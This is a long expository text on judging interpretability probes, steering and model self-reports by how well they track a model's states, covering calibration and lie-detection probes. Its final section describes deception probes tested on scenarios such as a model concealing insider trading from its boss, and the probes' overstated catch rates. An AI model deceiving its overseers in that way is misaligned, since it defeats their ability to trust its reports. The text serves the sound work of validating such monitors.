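# Validating interpretability tools and model self-reports by how reliably they track a model's states

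## Reading an AI system's output as an instrument reading

A thermometer is evidence of a room's temperature because its mercury rises and falls with that temperature, and people can read it without considering whether it intends anything. Many outputs that artificial intelligence researchers now rely on could be read the same way. Some come from interpretability tools, which are methods for working out what a neural network is computing from the numbers inside it. Others come from the network itself, as when a chatbot writes that it is 80% sure of an answer or that it finds a conversation interesting. People use both kinds of output to draw conclusions about whether a model is lying and whether it can tell when it is wrong.

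This section examines the position that an AI system's output can be evidence of a state because it varies with that state, regardless of what its source intends, if anything. A *reading* is any output that someone uses as evidence of a state, such as a tool's score, a description in words or a model's own statement. The *target state* is the fact about the world or the model that the reading should track. A reading has *correlational validity* to the degree that it varies with its target state, and not with other things, under stated conditions. Thermometers show why the definition has to mention other things and stated conditions. A thermometer in direct sunlight mostly registers the sun's heat, and a mercury thermometer doesn't work below about −39 °C, where mercury freezes.

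### Signs, signals and informants

Smoke and the word "fire" both mean fire, but in different ways. *Meaning* (Grice, 1957) gives the classic account of the difference. If a doctor says a child's spots mean measles, and the child doesn't have measles, then the doctor was wrong about what the spots meant. Grice called this natural meaning. Three rings on a bus's bell mean that the bus is full, and they still mean this when the conductor is mistaken and the bus has empty seats. Grice called this nonnatural meaning, and many philosophers now call it speaker meaning. It requires someone who intends to produce a belief in an audience, partly through the audience's recognising that intention.

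The same paper contrasts a photograph with a drawing. Suppose someone shows Mr X a photograph of another man being too familiar with Mrs X. Mr X would have drawn the same conclusion if he had found the photograph by accident, so the intentions of the person who showed it to him hardly matter. With a drawing of the same scene, they matter a great deal, because unless Mr X takes the drawing as an attempt to inform him, it could be a doodle. A model's sentence about itself resembles the drawing, since it is phrased as if someone were telling someone something. Treating it as an instrument reading means handling it like the photograph and judging it by how well sentences of that kind have matched the facts whenever someone could check.

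Natural meaning leaves open what connects a sign to the thing it is a sign of. Dretske (1983) argued in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* that the connection is lawful dependence. A ringing telephone carries the information that someone has dialled its number because, if the equipment works, it would not ring otherwise. If another telephone across town always rang at the same moments by chance, its ringing would carry no information about the first caller. In another of Dretske's examples, a thermometer that reads 72 °F carries the information that its own room is at 72 °F. It carries no information about a neighbour's room that happens to be at the same temperature, since it would have read the same if the neighbour had opened a window.

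The formal definition runs as follows. A signal *r* carries the information that *s* is *F*, for a receiver with background knowledge *k*, when

P(*s* is *F* | *r*, *k*) = 1, while P(*s* is *F* | *k*) < 1.

For Dretske, a signal carries information that something is true only if it makes certain what was previously uncertain. One of his reasons for requiring certainty applies to AI research, where tools are often used in chains. For example, one model describes another model's activity in words, and a third model grades the description. If information could be passed on with less than certainty, it could be lost along the chain even though each link seems reliable. Two links that each hold 91% of the time can make a chain that holds only about 83% of the time.

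Dretske's demand that a signal make a state certain rules out nearly every real instrument. Suppes immediately objected to it in *Probability and information*, a commentary on Dretske's theory, and Scarantino (2015), in *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker*, called it the Stringency Problem. For example, a ringing doorbell doesn't make it certain that there is a visitor, because children ring doorbells and run away. Scarantino's solution was to separate two things that Dretske's definition had combined. A signal carries *incremental* information about a state if it changes the probability of that state, relative to some background data. Its *overall support* for the state is how probable the state is given the signal. A signal can make a state many times more probable and still leave it improbable, which matters a great deal to anyone looking for rare states.

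A source that talks can be treated as an informant or as a mere source of information. Edward Craig drew this distinction in *Knowledge and the State of Nature* (1990) and tied the concept of knowledge to informants. Miranda Fricker illustrates it in *Group Testimony?*. Clocks, barometers and tree stumps are sources of information, and so is a friend who comes home from a match with a sunburned nose. The friend is also a source of information when someone upstairs overhears him telling a companion that he forgot the sun cream. He isn't addressing the person upstairs, who learns from his words much as one learns from the nose. Fricker also uses an example from the philosopher Annette Baier, in which Kant's neighbours set their routines by his walks. If he had slept in, they could have complained only that he was a bad clock, but a neighbour who asked him the time and was told a lie could have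 complained of betrayal.

On the instrument view, a model's remarks about itself can be evidence of its states if they reliably track them, whether or not the model means to inform anyone. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, argues that present-day language models cannot make assertions, because assertion rests on a kind of respect between speakers that they lack. In a footnote, he suggests that people might still learn things from these models as they do from reliable clocks, though some kinds of animal signal might be a better comparison. The suggestion is useful even to someone who rejects the argument about respect. People can rely on a clock because it has a good record, without judging whether it is sincere. However, a source with its own aims might keep a good record only while doing so served those aims.

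Cacioli (2026), in *Before You Interpret the Profile*, takes the same approach to the choices models make when asked to keep or withdraw an answer they have just given. The test is whether a model withdraws its wrong answers more often than its right ones. Cacioli grants that these choices are trained decision rules unrelated to introspection, but denies that this matters. A model that keeps every answer fails the test because its choices don't indicate which answers are correct, and a random number generator that produced "keep" 95% of the time would fail for the same reason.

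### What there is to read in a language model

A language model receives text as tokens, each a word or part of one. It passes them through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a list of several thousand numbers, called an *activation*, for each token. The last layer yields a probability for every possible next token. Anyone with access to the model can record the activations, but the numbers are unlabeled, so researchers need a way to infer the model's state from them.

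The simplest way to read a property from a model's activations is with a *probe*, a direction or simple classifier fitted to activations that gives a score for that property. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, built theirs by having a model answer 20 to 24 neutral questions under an instruction to be happy, and again under an instruction to be sad. They averaged the activations over each set of answers and subtracted the sad average from the happy one. After some rescaling, the difference is a direction, *v*, that points from sad to happy. The score for a new activation *h* is the dot product *h* · *v*, found by multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the products. A high score means that the activation lies far towards the happy end.

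The direction *v* that a probe uses to observe a state can also be used to alter it. In *steering*, a researcher replaces *h* with *h* + α*v* while the model is running, where α sets the strength of the change, and observes what the model does. If *v* is related to happiness, the replies should become more cheerful when α is positive and gloomier when it is negative.

A *self-report* is a model's statement about its own states, abilities, reasons or habits. It can be prose or a number, but numbers are easier to check. Martorell and Bianchi asked models to rate from 0 to 9 how happy they were. They averaged the ten digits, weighting each by the probability that the model gave it, rather than using only the digit the model produced. A model split evenly between 6 and 8 therefore scores 7. When a self-report and a probe score disagree, neither should be assumed correct. Both are readings that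 can be wrong about happiness, including the score from a probe fitted to forty-odd sets of answers.

### Three kinds of target

How to check a reading depends on what the reading is about. Readings about facts in the world are easy to check. If a model writes that it is 90% sure Canberra is the capital of Australia, anyone can look up the answer in an atlas. The atlas provides *ground truth*, which is knowledge of a target state that comes from somewhere other than the reading. With a few thousand such questions, anyone can count how often the answers given at 90% are correct. But correctness is a relation between the answer and the world, not a state of the model. Stated confidence that closely matches how often the answers are correct helps people decide when to rely on the model, but it doesn't show how the model arrived at the number.

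When the target lies inside the model, researchers can sometimes create it. They instruct a model to lie, train it to have a secret habit or add a direction to its activations, and then check whether the reading reflects the change. Researchers know what the reading of a *planted state* like this should show because they put the state there, but they may not have planted the one they intended. Martorell and Bianchi, for example, told their models to respond in the happiest way possible, deleted the instruction from the record and then scored the reply with the probe. They did this for four qualities in eight models, and in 31 of the 32 combinations the replies written to order scored significantly higher than replies written under the opposite instruction. But a reply written to be happy is also full of happy words, so a probe that responded only to the words would have passed too.

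A reading is hard to check when the state arises in ordinary use and nobody deliberately put it there. Examples include a representation that the current conversation is a test, or something that functions like interest. No reference lists such states, so researchers can only compare the reading with other readings, each of them open to doubt.

Evidence that a tool works on planted states supports trusting it on natural ones only under further assumptions. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) treats benchmarks, the standard tests of machine learning, as measuring instruments, and holds that validity belongs to an interpretation of a score rather than to the instrument. It writes this as *M* ∧ *A* → *I*, meaning that a measurement *M* supports an inference *I* only together with some assumptions *A*. For example, we can infer that a tool will do as well on new cases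 as on the test cases if there are many test cases, they played no part in building the tool, and they are drawn independently from the same population as the new ones. Lies that a researcher has ordered and lies that a model produces unprompted appear to be different populations, so extrapolating from one to the other needs its own evidence. Whether a lie detector is valid can therefore be answered only for a specified kind of lie.

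### Measuring the match

For a state that is either present or absent, two rates describe a detector's performance. The *hit rate* is how often the detector raises an alarm when the state is present, and the *false-positive rate* is how often it does so when the state is absent. Neither rate is enough on its own, since a detector that always raises an alarm has a hit rate of 100%. Most detectors produce a graded score, and the user chooses the threshold above which a score counts as an alarm. Lowering the threshold increases both hits and false positives.

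Because the choice of threshold is somewhat arbitrary, researchers often report the *AUROC*, a single figure that covers all thresholds. It is the area under the receiver operating characteristic, a curve that plots the hit rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen case with the state scores higher than a randomly chosen case without it. Suppose three lies score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three honest answers score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The lie scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

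None of these figures depends on how common the state is, and for that reason none of them indicates how far to believe an alarm. Take a detector with a hit rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%, and a state that is present in 1 case in 1,000. Over 100,000 cases the counts come out like this:

| | State present | State absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 | 999 | 1,094 |
| No alarm | 5 | 98,901 | 98,906 |
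| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Of 1,094 alarms, 95 are right, which is about 9%. The detector has not malfunctioned. One per cent of a very large number of innocent cases is simply more than 95% of a very small number of guilty ones. In general, with hit rate *h*, false-positive rate *f* and base rate *b*,

P(state | alarm) = *hb* / (*hb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

Researchers commonly test detectors on sets in which half the cases have the state (*b* = 0.5). On such a set, 99% of the same detector's alarms are correct. Its AUROC, using only the presence or absence of an alarm as the score, is 0.97 both here and at a base rate of 1 in 1,000. For half of the alarms to be correct at that lower base rate, the false-positive rate would have to fall tenfold, to about 0.1%.

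Scarantino's distinction between incremental information and overall support is useful here. The alarm raises the probability of the state from 0.1% to 8.7%, a factor of 87. On his logarithmic measure of incremental information, log₂ of the new probability over the old one, that is 6.4 bits, compared with one bit for a coin toss. Overall support is still poor, so the alarm is a good reason to check again but not to draw a conclusion. If a second detector with the same two rates also gave an alarm, the probability would rise from 8.7% to 90% if its mistakes were independent of the first detector's, but would not change if it made the same mistakes in the same places.

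Many states come in degrees, and for these the usual measure is the correlation coefficient *r*, which runs from −1 to 1 and shows how closely two quantities follow a straight-line relationship. Its square is the *variance explained*, the share of the variation in one quantity that can be predicted from the other. A correlation of 0.5 therefore explains only a quarter of the variance, and one of 0.2 only 4%. Correlation also ignores constant errors. A thermometer that always reads five degrees too high correlates perfectly with the temperature. Validation studies therefore sometimes add measures of agreement, which fall when two sets of numbers move together but differ in level. *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (2026), which checks the scores that a language model gives to texts, reports two such measures alongside the correlation.

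That paper's language model scored the same texts in five separate runs, and the runs agreed almost perfectly, with coefficients between 0.994 and 0.996. This agreement shows that the instrument is consistent, but not that it measures what it is meant to measure. In the paper's example, a prompt that asks whether a text mentions AI safety does not necessarily measure how worried the author is about AI safety.

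### When there is no answer to check against

Thermometers once had no ground truth either. People could feel that some objects were hotter than others, but they had no obvious reason to treat the height of a column of mercury as a measure of what they felt. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) traces how people came to trust the thermometer over touch. The mercury's height roughly matched felt warmth, different observers got the same reading, and using the thermometer made other regularities clearer: samples of one substance melted at nearly the same reading, and the pressure of a gas rose almost linearly with the reading. Eventually the kinetic theory of heat explained why mercury expands. Touch had been accurate enough to start this process but was too unreliable to remain the standard, and by then people took it to be wrong when it disagreed with the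 thermometer.

Cronbach and Meehl wrote for psychologists, who wanted to measure things like anxiety but had no criterion they could fully accept. A *construct* is a quantity of this kind that nobody can observe directly, and *construct validity* is the case, built from several kinds of evidence, that a measure captures it. Their main example is an imaginary test, X, that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed an exam. X might measure proneness to anxiety, but it might equally measure academic ambition, since ambitious students have more to lose from failing. So the investigator collects more evidence. Scores on X follow the expected order across diagnosed groups, from patients with anxiety states at the top to psychopathic personalities at the bottom. X correlates 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, 0.45 with how tense fraternity brothers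 judge the student to be, and also with how badly painful electric shocks disrupt the student's thinking. It has almost no correlation with social class or career aims, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation.

The example shows most of what a researcher can use in place of an answer key. One option is to compare groups that ought to differ. Thurstone and Chave, who built a scale of attitudes towards the church, showed that church members scored differently on it from people who stayed away. Finding no difference would have counted heavily against the scale. Perfect separation would also have been suspicious, because some people attend church without enthusiasm. For a language model, the groups might be two copies of the model, only one of which researchers have trained to have a particular habit, or two sets of conversations that should put the model in different states.

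Another resource is agreement with a different method, or *convergent validity*. The methods must differ because, as Campbell and Fiske (1959) pointed out in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, any score mixes the trait with the method of measuring it, so two tests may agree because they share a format. They proposed measuring several traits by several methods and putting all the correlations in one table. Two measures of the same trait by different methods ought to correlate more strongly than measures of different traits do, even when those share a method, but often they do not. In data from 1934, schoolchildren rated one another and also took a word-association test meant to reveal the same traits. Classmates' ratings of a child's honesty correlated strongly with their ratings of the child's courtesy (*r* = 0.74), but only weakly with honesty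 on the word-association test (*r* = 0.12). The ratings mostly reflected whether classmates thought well of a child. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* marks the approach's 65th anniversary by extending it to traits that researchers estimate from several indicators at once.

The schoolchildren example has a recent parallel in language models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compares what models report about their own behaviour with ratings of that behaviour. On a trait close to helpfulness, the self-reports correlated 0.53 with ratings by other language models (28% of variance explained), which would have passed for decent confirmation. They correlated only 0.18 with human ratings of the same samples (3% of variance). The questionnaire had high internal consistency throughout. It is uncertain why the two sets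 of ratings differ, but whatever the cause, Campbell and Fiske's argument supports the paper's advice to check model judges of abstract traits against people rather than more models. As with the second alarm, agreement between judges confirms nothing if they make the same errors.

The schoolchildren's ratings also illustrate a failure of *discriminant validity*, the requirement that a measure be distinct from measures of other things. A probe for deception that scores equally high on fiction, role-play and heated argument may be detecting drama instead. Researchers tend to neglect this check, probably because it involves looking for correlations they hope not to find. The check can also limit how much of a test's variance can be attributed to the intended trait. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test of creativity, which they define as independent of knowledge. If the test correlates 0.40 with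 a test of arithmetical knowledge, then at least 16% of its variance (0.40 squared) has nothing to do with creativity. If it correlates 0.60 with performance on an inventive laboratory puzzle, then perhaps 36% or more of its variance reflects creativity. Creativity therefore accounts for somewhere between 36% and 84% of the variance. That range is wide, but reporting it is more honest than simply calling the test "valid".

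The last check is to intervene, either by changing the state to see whether the reading changes too, or by changing something irrelevant to see whether the reading stays the same. Psychologists have put people through experiences meant to induce a state and checked whether a test detected it. They have also told people to make themselves look good to an employer, to measure how much a personality score changes when the personality presumably hasn't. Such manipulations are crude in people. Language models are far better subjects because an experimenter can rerun the same conversation as often as necessary and change a single direction in the activations or a single word in the question.

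How much weight to give evidence from interventions depends on what validity means. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares three accounts. On the causal account, which the psychologist Denny Borsboom defends, a measure is valid only if the construct exists and differences in it cause the differences in scores. Freiesleben finds this too demanding for capabilities such as reasoning, since interpretability research has mostly found mechanisms for narrow behaviours and nobody has located a single thing in a model that is its reasoning ability. On the second account, from Samuel Messick and Michael Kane, validity requires only that the evidence warrant the inferences people draw from a score, which leaves largely open what the score measures. Freiesleben therefore prefers Cronbach and Meehl's view, on which a construct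 gets its meaning from its place in a network of lawlike relations to other constructs and to observations. That view seems right for broad capabilities. But when a researcher has just added a direction to a model's activations, the direction is known to exist, so there seems no reason to settle for less than the causal standard. Natural states, such as awareness of being tested, fall between these two cases, which is a large part of why measures of them are hard to validate.

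### When the text drives both

A calendar correlates with the temperature because both depend on the season, but it does not respond to the temperature. In much of Europe, July is warm and January is cold, so a prisoner in a windowless cell could use a calendar to guess the temperature outside with fair success. If someone lit a bonfire in the garden in January, a thermometer beside it would show the rise in temperature, but the calendar would still show January.

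In a language model, the text of the conversation plays the role of the season. Suppose a model has 50 conversations about a bereavement and 50 about something neutral, and some internal state of sadness (whatever that amounts to in a model) is present in 40 of the bereavement conversations and 10 of the neutral ones. After each conversation, someone asks the model how sad it is. It gives a high rating in 80% of the bereavement conversations and 20% of the neutral ones, solely because of their subject. The state is present in 50 conversations, and the rating is high in 34 of them (32 about bereavement and 2 neutral). The state is absent in the other 50, and the rating is high in 16 of them (8 about bereavement and 8 neutral). The hit rate is therefore 68%, the false-positive rate is 32%, and the correlation is 0.36, three times the correlation for the schoolchildren's honesty. Yet the rating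 is high in 80% of the bereavement conversations and 20% of the neutral ones whether or not the state is present.

One precaution is to give an outside reader only the transcript and see whether they can predict the state as well as the rating does. Another is to compare only conversations on the same subject, as in the last step of the example. Neither fully separates the state from the text. Within a single model, the text determines the activations, apart from tiny numerical noise, so no collection of ordinary conversations, however large, can hold the text exactly constant while the state varies. That requires an intervention, such as steering, which changes the state without changing the text. Another option is to give the same text to two versions of a model, only one of which contains a planted state.

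Steering experiments need their own controls, because steering a model hard enough in any direction may disturb its answers. Martorell and Bianchi therefore also steered two of their smaller models along 20 random directions of the same length, to see how much of the effect came from steering in general. If a model's rating changes when an experimenter steers a state, then the state *can* influence the rating. But this doesn't show how much the state influences the rating in an ordinary conversation, where the model could base it directly on the words.

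A reading that depends on its target only through the text can still be informative. Dretske accepted that a barometer carries information about coming weather, although the two are correlated only through the present state of the atmosphere. The value of such a reading depends on what the observer already knows, which is the *k* in his definition. Someone who already knows the date learns nothing from a calendar, and people who examine a model have usually read the conversation. The reading also fails when the text doesn't reflect the model's state. If a model has a hidden habit but its conversations look just like those of a model without one, a reading that follows the text will be the same for both.

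## Stated confidence checked against correct answers

When a model answers a factual question and states how sure it is, anyone with an answer key can check the stated confidence. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that language models could assign well-calibrated scores to answers on several kinds of multiple-choice question. Later studies cover more models and harder material, and their results are more mixed. They also leave open whether a confidence score that predicts correct answers is evidence of anything inside the model.

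### Calibration and discrimination

A model's confidence is *calibrated* if answers given at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and likewise at every other level. It *discriminates* if right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. A model can have either property without the other. Suppose two models answer the same ten questions, and both get the same seven right and three wrong:

| | Confidence in the 7 right answers | Confidence in the 3 wrong answers | Average confidence | Share correct | AUROC |
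|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.5 |
| Model B | 99% | 95% | 97.8% | 70% | 1 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to check. Model B is badly overconfident, but a user who noticed that its errors all had stated confidence below 99% could find all three by checking every answer below that level.

The usual measure of calibration is *expected calibration error*, or ECE. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, usually ten of equal width, and find the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each bin. ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. It is 0 for Model A and 0.278 for Model B, whose answers all fall in the top bin. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, uses a similar pair of models to argue that the less useful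 model can get the better ECE.

Poor calibration is also the easier fault to fix. With enough marked answers, a user can make a table that converts a model's stated confidence into how often it is right. The table keeps the answers in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change. It can't help separate Model A's right answers from its wrong ones, because Model A gives every answer the same score.

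### Words, token probabilities and probes

The simplest way to get a confidence reading is to ask for it. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, asked five open models for their best guess and the probability that it was correct. A second reading comes from the probabilities that the model assigns to the tokens of its answer. Kim and Kang took the geometric mean of these, so that long answers didn't score lower merely for being long. The third is a probe. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the standard form:

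P(correct | *h*) = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*),

where *h* is an activation, σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and researchers fit *w* and *b* to answers that they have already marked.

Kim and Kang compared the first two readings on the same answers, across four sets of questions. Stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.70. Token probability had an AUROC of 0.57 when the answer followed the bare question, but 0.76 when it followed the prompt that had originally produced it. Average token confidence rose from 15% with the bare question to 73% with the original prompt, although the answers were identical. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, the change of context reversed which reading better separated correct from incorrect answers, by a margin too large to attribute to chance. A claim that one reading beats the other therefore means little unless it specifies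 the text that came before the answer.

Stated confidence can be a coarse measure. Cacioli cites work by Dai in which more than 78% of ratings on a scale from 0 to 100 fell on three round numbers, which leaves many answers tied.

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compares stated confidence with a probe of the model's activations, using 3,020 forecasts by a model with 8 billion parameters. The two measures discriminated about equally well (AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.758), but the probe's expected calibration error was 0.044, compared with 0.093 for stated confidence. Forecasts stated at 93% confidence were right 70% of the time, and those stated at 75% were right 44% of the time. The probe stayed better calibrated on forecasts from new sources. However, the researchers fitted the probe to labelled outcomes and made no such adjustment to the stated confidence. Since the probe ranked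 the forecasts no better, a table converting stated confidence to observed accuracy might have closed most of the gap. The result is therefore weak evidence that the activations held information about correctness that the stated confidence lacked.

### Harder questions and unfamiliar subjects

Models' stated confidence is poorly calibrated on very hard questions. *Humanity's Last Exam* is a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions. In Scale AI's figures of 18 February 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 45.9% correctly, with a calibration error of 50 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 34.4% correctly, with an error of 46 points, and Llama 4 Maverick answered 5.7% correctly, with an error of 83 points. Scale Labs computes the error from the confidence the models state, as a root-mean-square gap between confidence and accuracy, which gives large gaps extra weight. For all eight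 models listed, accuracy and error add up to between 80 and 96. This is roughly what would happen if every model stated a confidence of 80% to 96% regardless of how often it was right. All three models named here now have successors.

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tests a retraining method on data similar to its training data and on unfamiliar data. In one comparison, the model answers each question several times, and its confidence is the average it states for the most common answer. Retraining cut the calibration error from 17.6 to 9.7 points on familiar data and from 30.5 to 18.2 on unfamiliar data, where the error was still nearly twice as large.

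The evidence conflicts on whether a model's stated confidence is more reliable when it reasons before answering. *Read Your Own Mind* (2025) recommends that users give a model enough computation before trusting the confidence it reports, but *Multiple Choice Questions* (2025) found that reasoning first significantly increased models' confidence in wrong answers.

Even here, the ground truth needs checking. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse suggested that about 30% of the exam's answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. When the answer key is wrong, a model that is rightly confident looks overconfident. Cacioli found a similar problem in the marking program used for an earlier version of the paper. It missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's, because it often failed to recognise a correct answer inside a longer sentence. With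 better marking, the model whose confidence had seemed the most informative of four fell to third.

### Separating confidence from skill

Confidence discriminates better on easy tasks than on hard ones, even in a system that monitors itself perfectly. Suppose a model reads sentences and judges whether someone has deleted a "the". Its skill at this task is

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-positive rate),

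where *z* converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A model that reports a deletion in 84% of altered sentences and 16% of intact ones has a *d′* of about 2. With rates of 69% and 31%, *d′* is about 1. Now suppose that in both cases the model's confidence perfectly reflects the strength of the evidence behind each judgement. Under the standard assumptions, that confidence would tell right judgements from wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.80 in the first case and 0.66 in the second. The difference comes entirely from skill at spotting deletions.

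Psychologists correct for this with *meta-d′*, the *d′* that an ideal self-monitor would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. Dividing meta-*d′* by *d′* gives the *M-ratio*, which is 1 when the ratings use all the information behind the judgements. If the more skilled model above gave ratings with an AUROC of only 0.66, its meta-*d′* would be 1 and its M-ratio 0.5.

Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, applied this to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models judged whether sentences were positive or negative, whether they came from speech or writing, and whether a "the" was missing, with at least 10,000 sentences per task. The M-ratios ran from about 0.65 to about 0.90, so confidence carried most but not all of the available information. Across the nine combinations of model and task, AUROC mostly rose with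 skill at the task (a rank correlation of 0.9 with *d′*). In one comparison, it ranked two results in the wrong order: Mistral's confidence about speech and writing had a lower AUROC but a higher M-ratio than DeepSeek's about positive and negative sentences. Servajean and Servajean explicitly take the instrument view, asking only whether the ratings predict correct judgements and making no claim that the models monitor themselves.

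Meta-*d′* requires a choice between two alternatives, and most questions that people ask a chatbot don't offer one. Cacioli argues that forcing open-ended questions into this framework pushes the M-ratio towards 1 whatever the model does, and withdrew earlier results obtained that way. The replacement is the share of the uncertainty about correctness that confidence removes:

*I*(correct; confidence) / *H*(correct),

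where *I* is mutual information and *H* is entropy. Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered trivia questions, and their token probabilities removed between 15% and 30% of the uncertainty. On a second set of questions the range was 8.5% to 16%. Gemma 2, the most accurate of the four on trivia, had the least informative confidence there. For every model, confidence was least informative on science and technology.

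### How much the question gives away

If a model is strong in science and weak in history, anyone could predict many of its mistakes from the subject of the question, without learning anything about its state when it answered. Similarly, a person with a calendar can predict the temperature from the season without measuring it with a thermometer.

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, measured how well the question alone predicts whether a model will answer correctly. They trained a classifier on the output of sBERT, a model with 22.7 million parameters that is too small to hold much factual knowledge, to predict whether Llama-3-8B would answer each question correctly. The AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.83 across six datasets. On the dataset where it was 0.83, a probe on Llama's own activations scored 0.89, only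 0.06 higher. When the test questions came from subjects absent from the training data, the classifier's score fell to 0.58 and the probe's to 0.70. The probe's lead roughly doubled, so Llama's activations did add something. But Llama also processes text much better than sBERT, so it may simply have extracted more from the question.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, removed most of that advantage by using outside models of similar size. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own activations or another model's activations for the same question. Over all the questions, a model's own activations gave no reliable advantage. But any two models were both right or both wrong on about 75% to 80% of questions, so a sign that one would succeed usually applied to the other too. The researchers therefore looked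 separately at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. Among these, a model's own activations did better on factual questions, closing about 5% of the gap between the best outside probe and a perfect score, but still gave no advantage in mathematics. One plausible explanation is that models differ in which facts they have stored but find the same mathematics problems hard.

Kim and Kang kept each question constant and varied the answer, giving each model either the correct answer or another model's plausible wrong one and asking for the probability that it was correct. Stated confidence barely distinguished correct answers from wrong ones. This suggests that much of its usual AUROC comes from differences between easy and hard questions, and that it is a poor guide to which of two answers to the same question is right.

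### From an internal state to a stated number

Interventions can show whether stated confidence depends on an internal state. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) studied mainly Gemma 3 27B, whose stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.71 on trivia. Their prompt contained a question, the model's answer, a line break and then a request for a confidence rating. Because the model processes text from left to right, its activation at the line break cannot depend on the request that follows. The researchers copied this activation from a low-confidence trial into a high-confidence one. The stated confidence fell, although the question and answer in the prompt had not changed. Copying between two high-confidence trials produced no such shift. The activation at the line break explained 38% of the variance in stated confidence, while six measures based on token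 probabilities together explained 10%.

So the model's stated confidence depends partly on a state that forms before anyone asks for a rating. There is some evidence against this state being a stored impression of how hard the question looked, since steering the model at the last token before its answer, when it had already read the whole question, had no effect on the rating.

A state can control what a model reports and does while being a poor guide to whether its answers are right. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, let models decline multiple-choice questions. Gemma 3 27B declined 66.5% of them when steered towards low confidence and 7.0% when steered towards high confidence. Part of this effect is built in, because they derived the steering direction by contrasting trials in which answering was much more probable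 than declining with trials in which it was only slightly more probable. Their probes are more informative. The model's activations just before it answered explained 39% of the variance in stated confidence and 58% of the variance in token confidence, but predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.59.

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar separation in model activations. The direction that best indicated accuracy was nearly perpendicular to the one that best indicated stated confidence, with a cosine below 0.04, so moving an activation along one would barely change its score on the other.

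Probes trained to detect correct answers can also pick up a model's own judgement of its answers. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) had four models answer questions about mathematics and film casts, then asked each model whether its answer was right. Lu trained probes for correctness in one subject and tested them in the other, using only cases where the model had misjudged its answer. In all eight comparisons, the probes tended to score wrong answers that the model endorsed above right answers that it rejected, with AUROCs for this ranking between 0.57 and 0.87. A probe that tracked correctness would have ranked them the other way. Lu deliberately selected cases where correctness and the model's verdict conflict. In ordinary use the two usually agree, so a probe can pass the usual tests as a detector of true answers when it mostly detects answers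 that the model would endorse.

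## Detectors of deception

A probe that tracks what a model would endorse, rather than what is true, is poor at checking facts but might be good at detecting lies, since a liar asserts something they wouldn't endorse if nothing were at stake. Researchers have built many such detectors, which usually do very well on the kind of lie they were built from and much worse on other kinds. It is often hard to tell whether the test examples were lies.

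### Building a deception probe

Several studies from 2026 start from a method that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes it in detail. Researchers take a couple of hundred simple statements of fact, such as that the blue whale is the largest mammal. They put each statement into a transcript as if the model had written it, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. The reply is the same both times, so any difference in the activations must come from the instruction.

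Next, they run the model on the transcripts and record its activation at one layer for every token of the reply except the last five. Leaving out the ending hides from the probe whether the statement is true, because "The blue whale is the" could still continue with "largest" or "smallest". They then fit a direction *w* and an offset *b* by logistic regression, as for the correctness probes in the last section, but with the labels "honest" and "deceptive". A new reply of *T* tokens gets the average score of its tokens:

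*s* = (1/*T*) Σ (*w* · *h*ₜ + *b*).

The user also needs a threshold. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, set theirs so that 1% of a model's replies to everyday requests would raise an alarm. The test uses replies that the model writes in situations not used to fit the probe. In one, the model acts as a trader and conceals from its boss that it used inside information.

In situations like this, the original probe had AUROCs above 0.96. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that it caught at least 96% of lies at a false-positive rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce that performance only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The code set the threshold from the scores of single tokens, although the probe classifies whole replies by their average score. With the threshold corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of lies in a set of role-playing scenarios,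 down from 96%. The correction doesn't affect the AUROCs.

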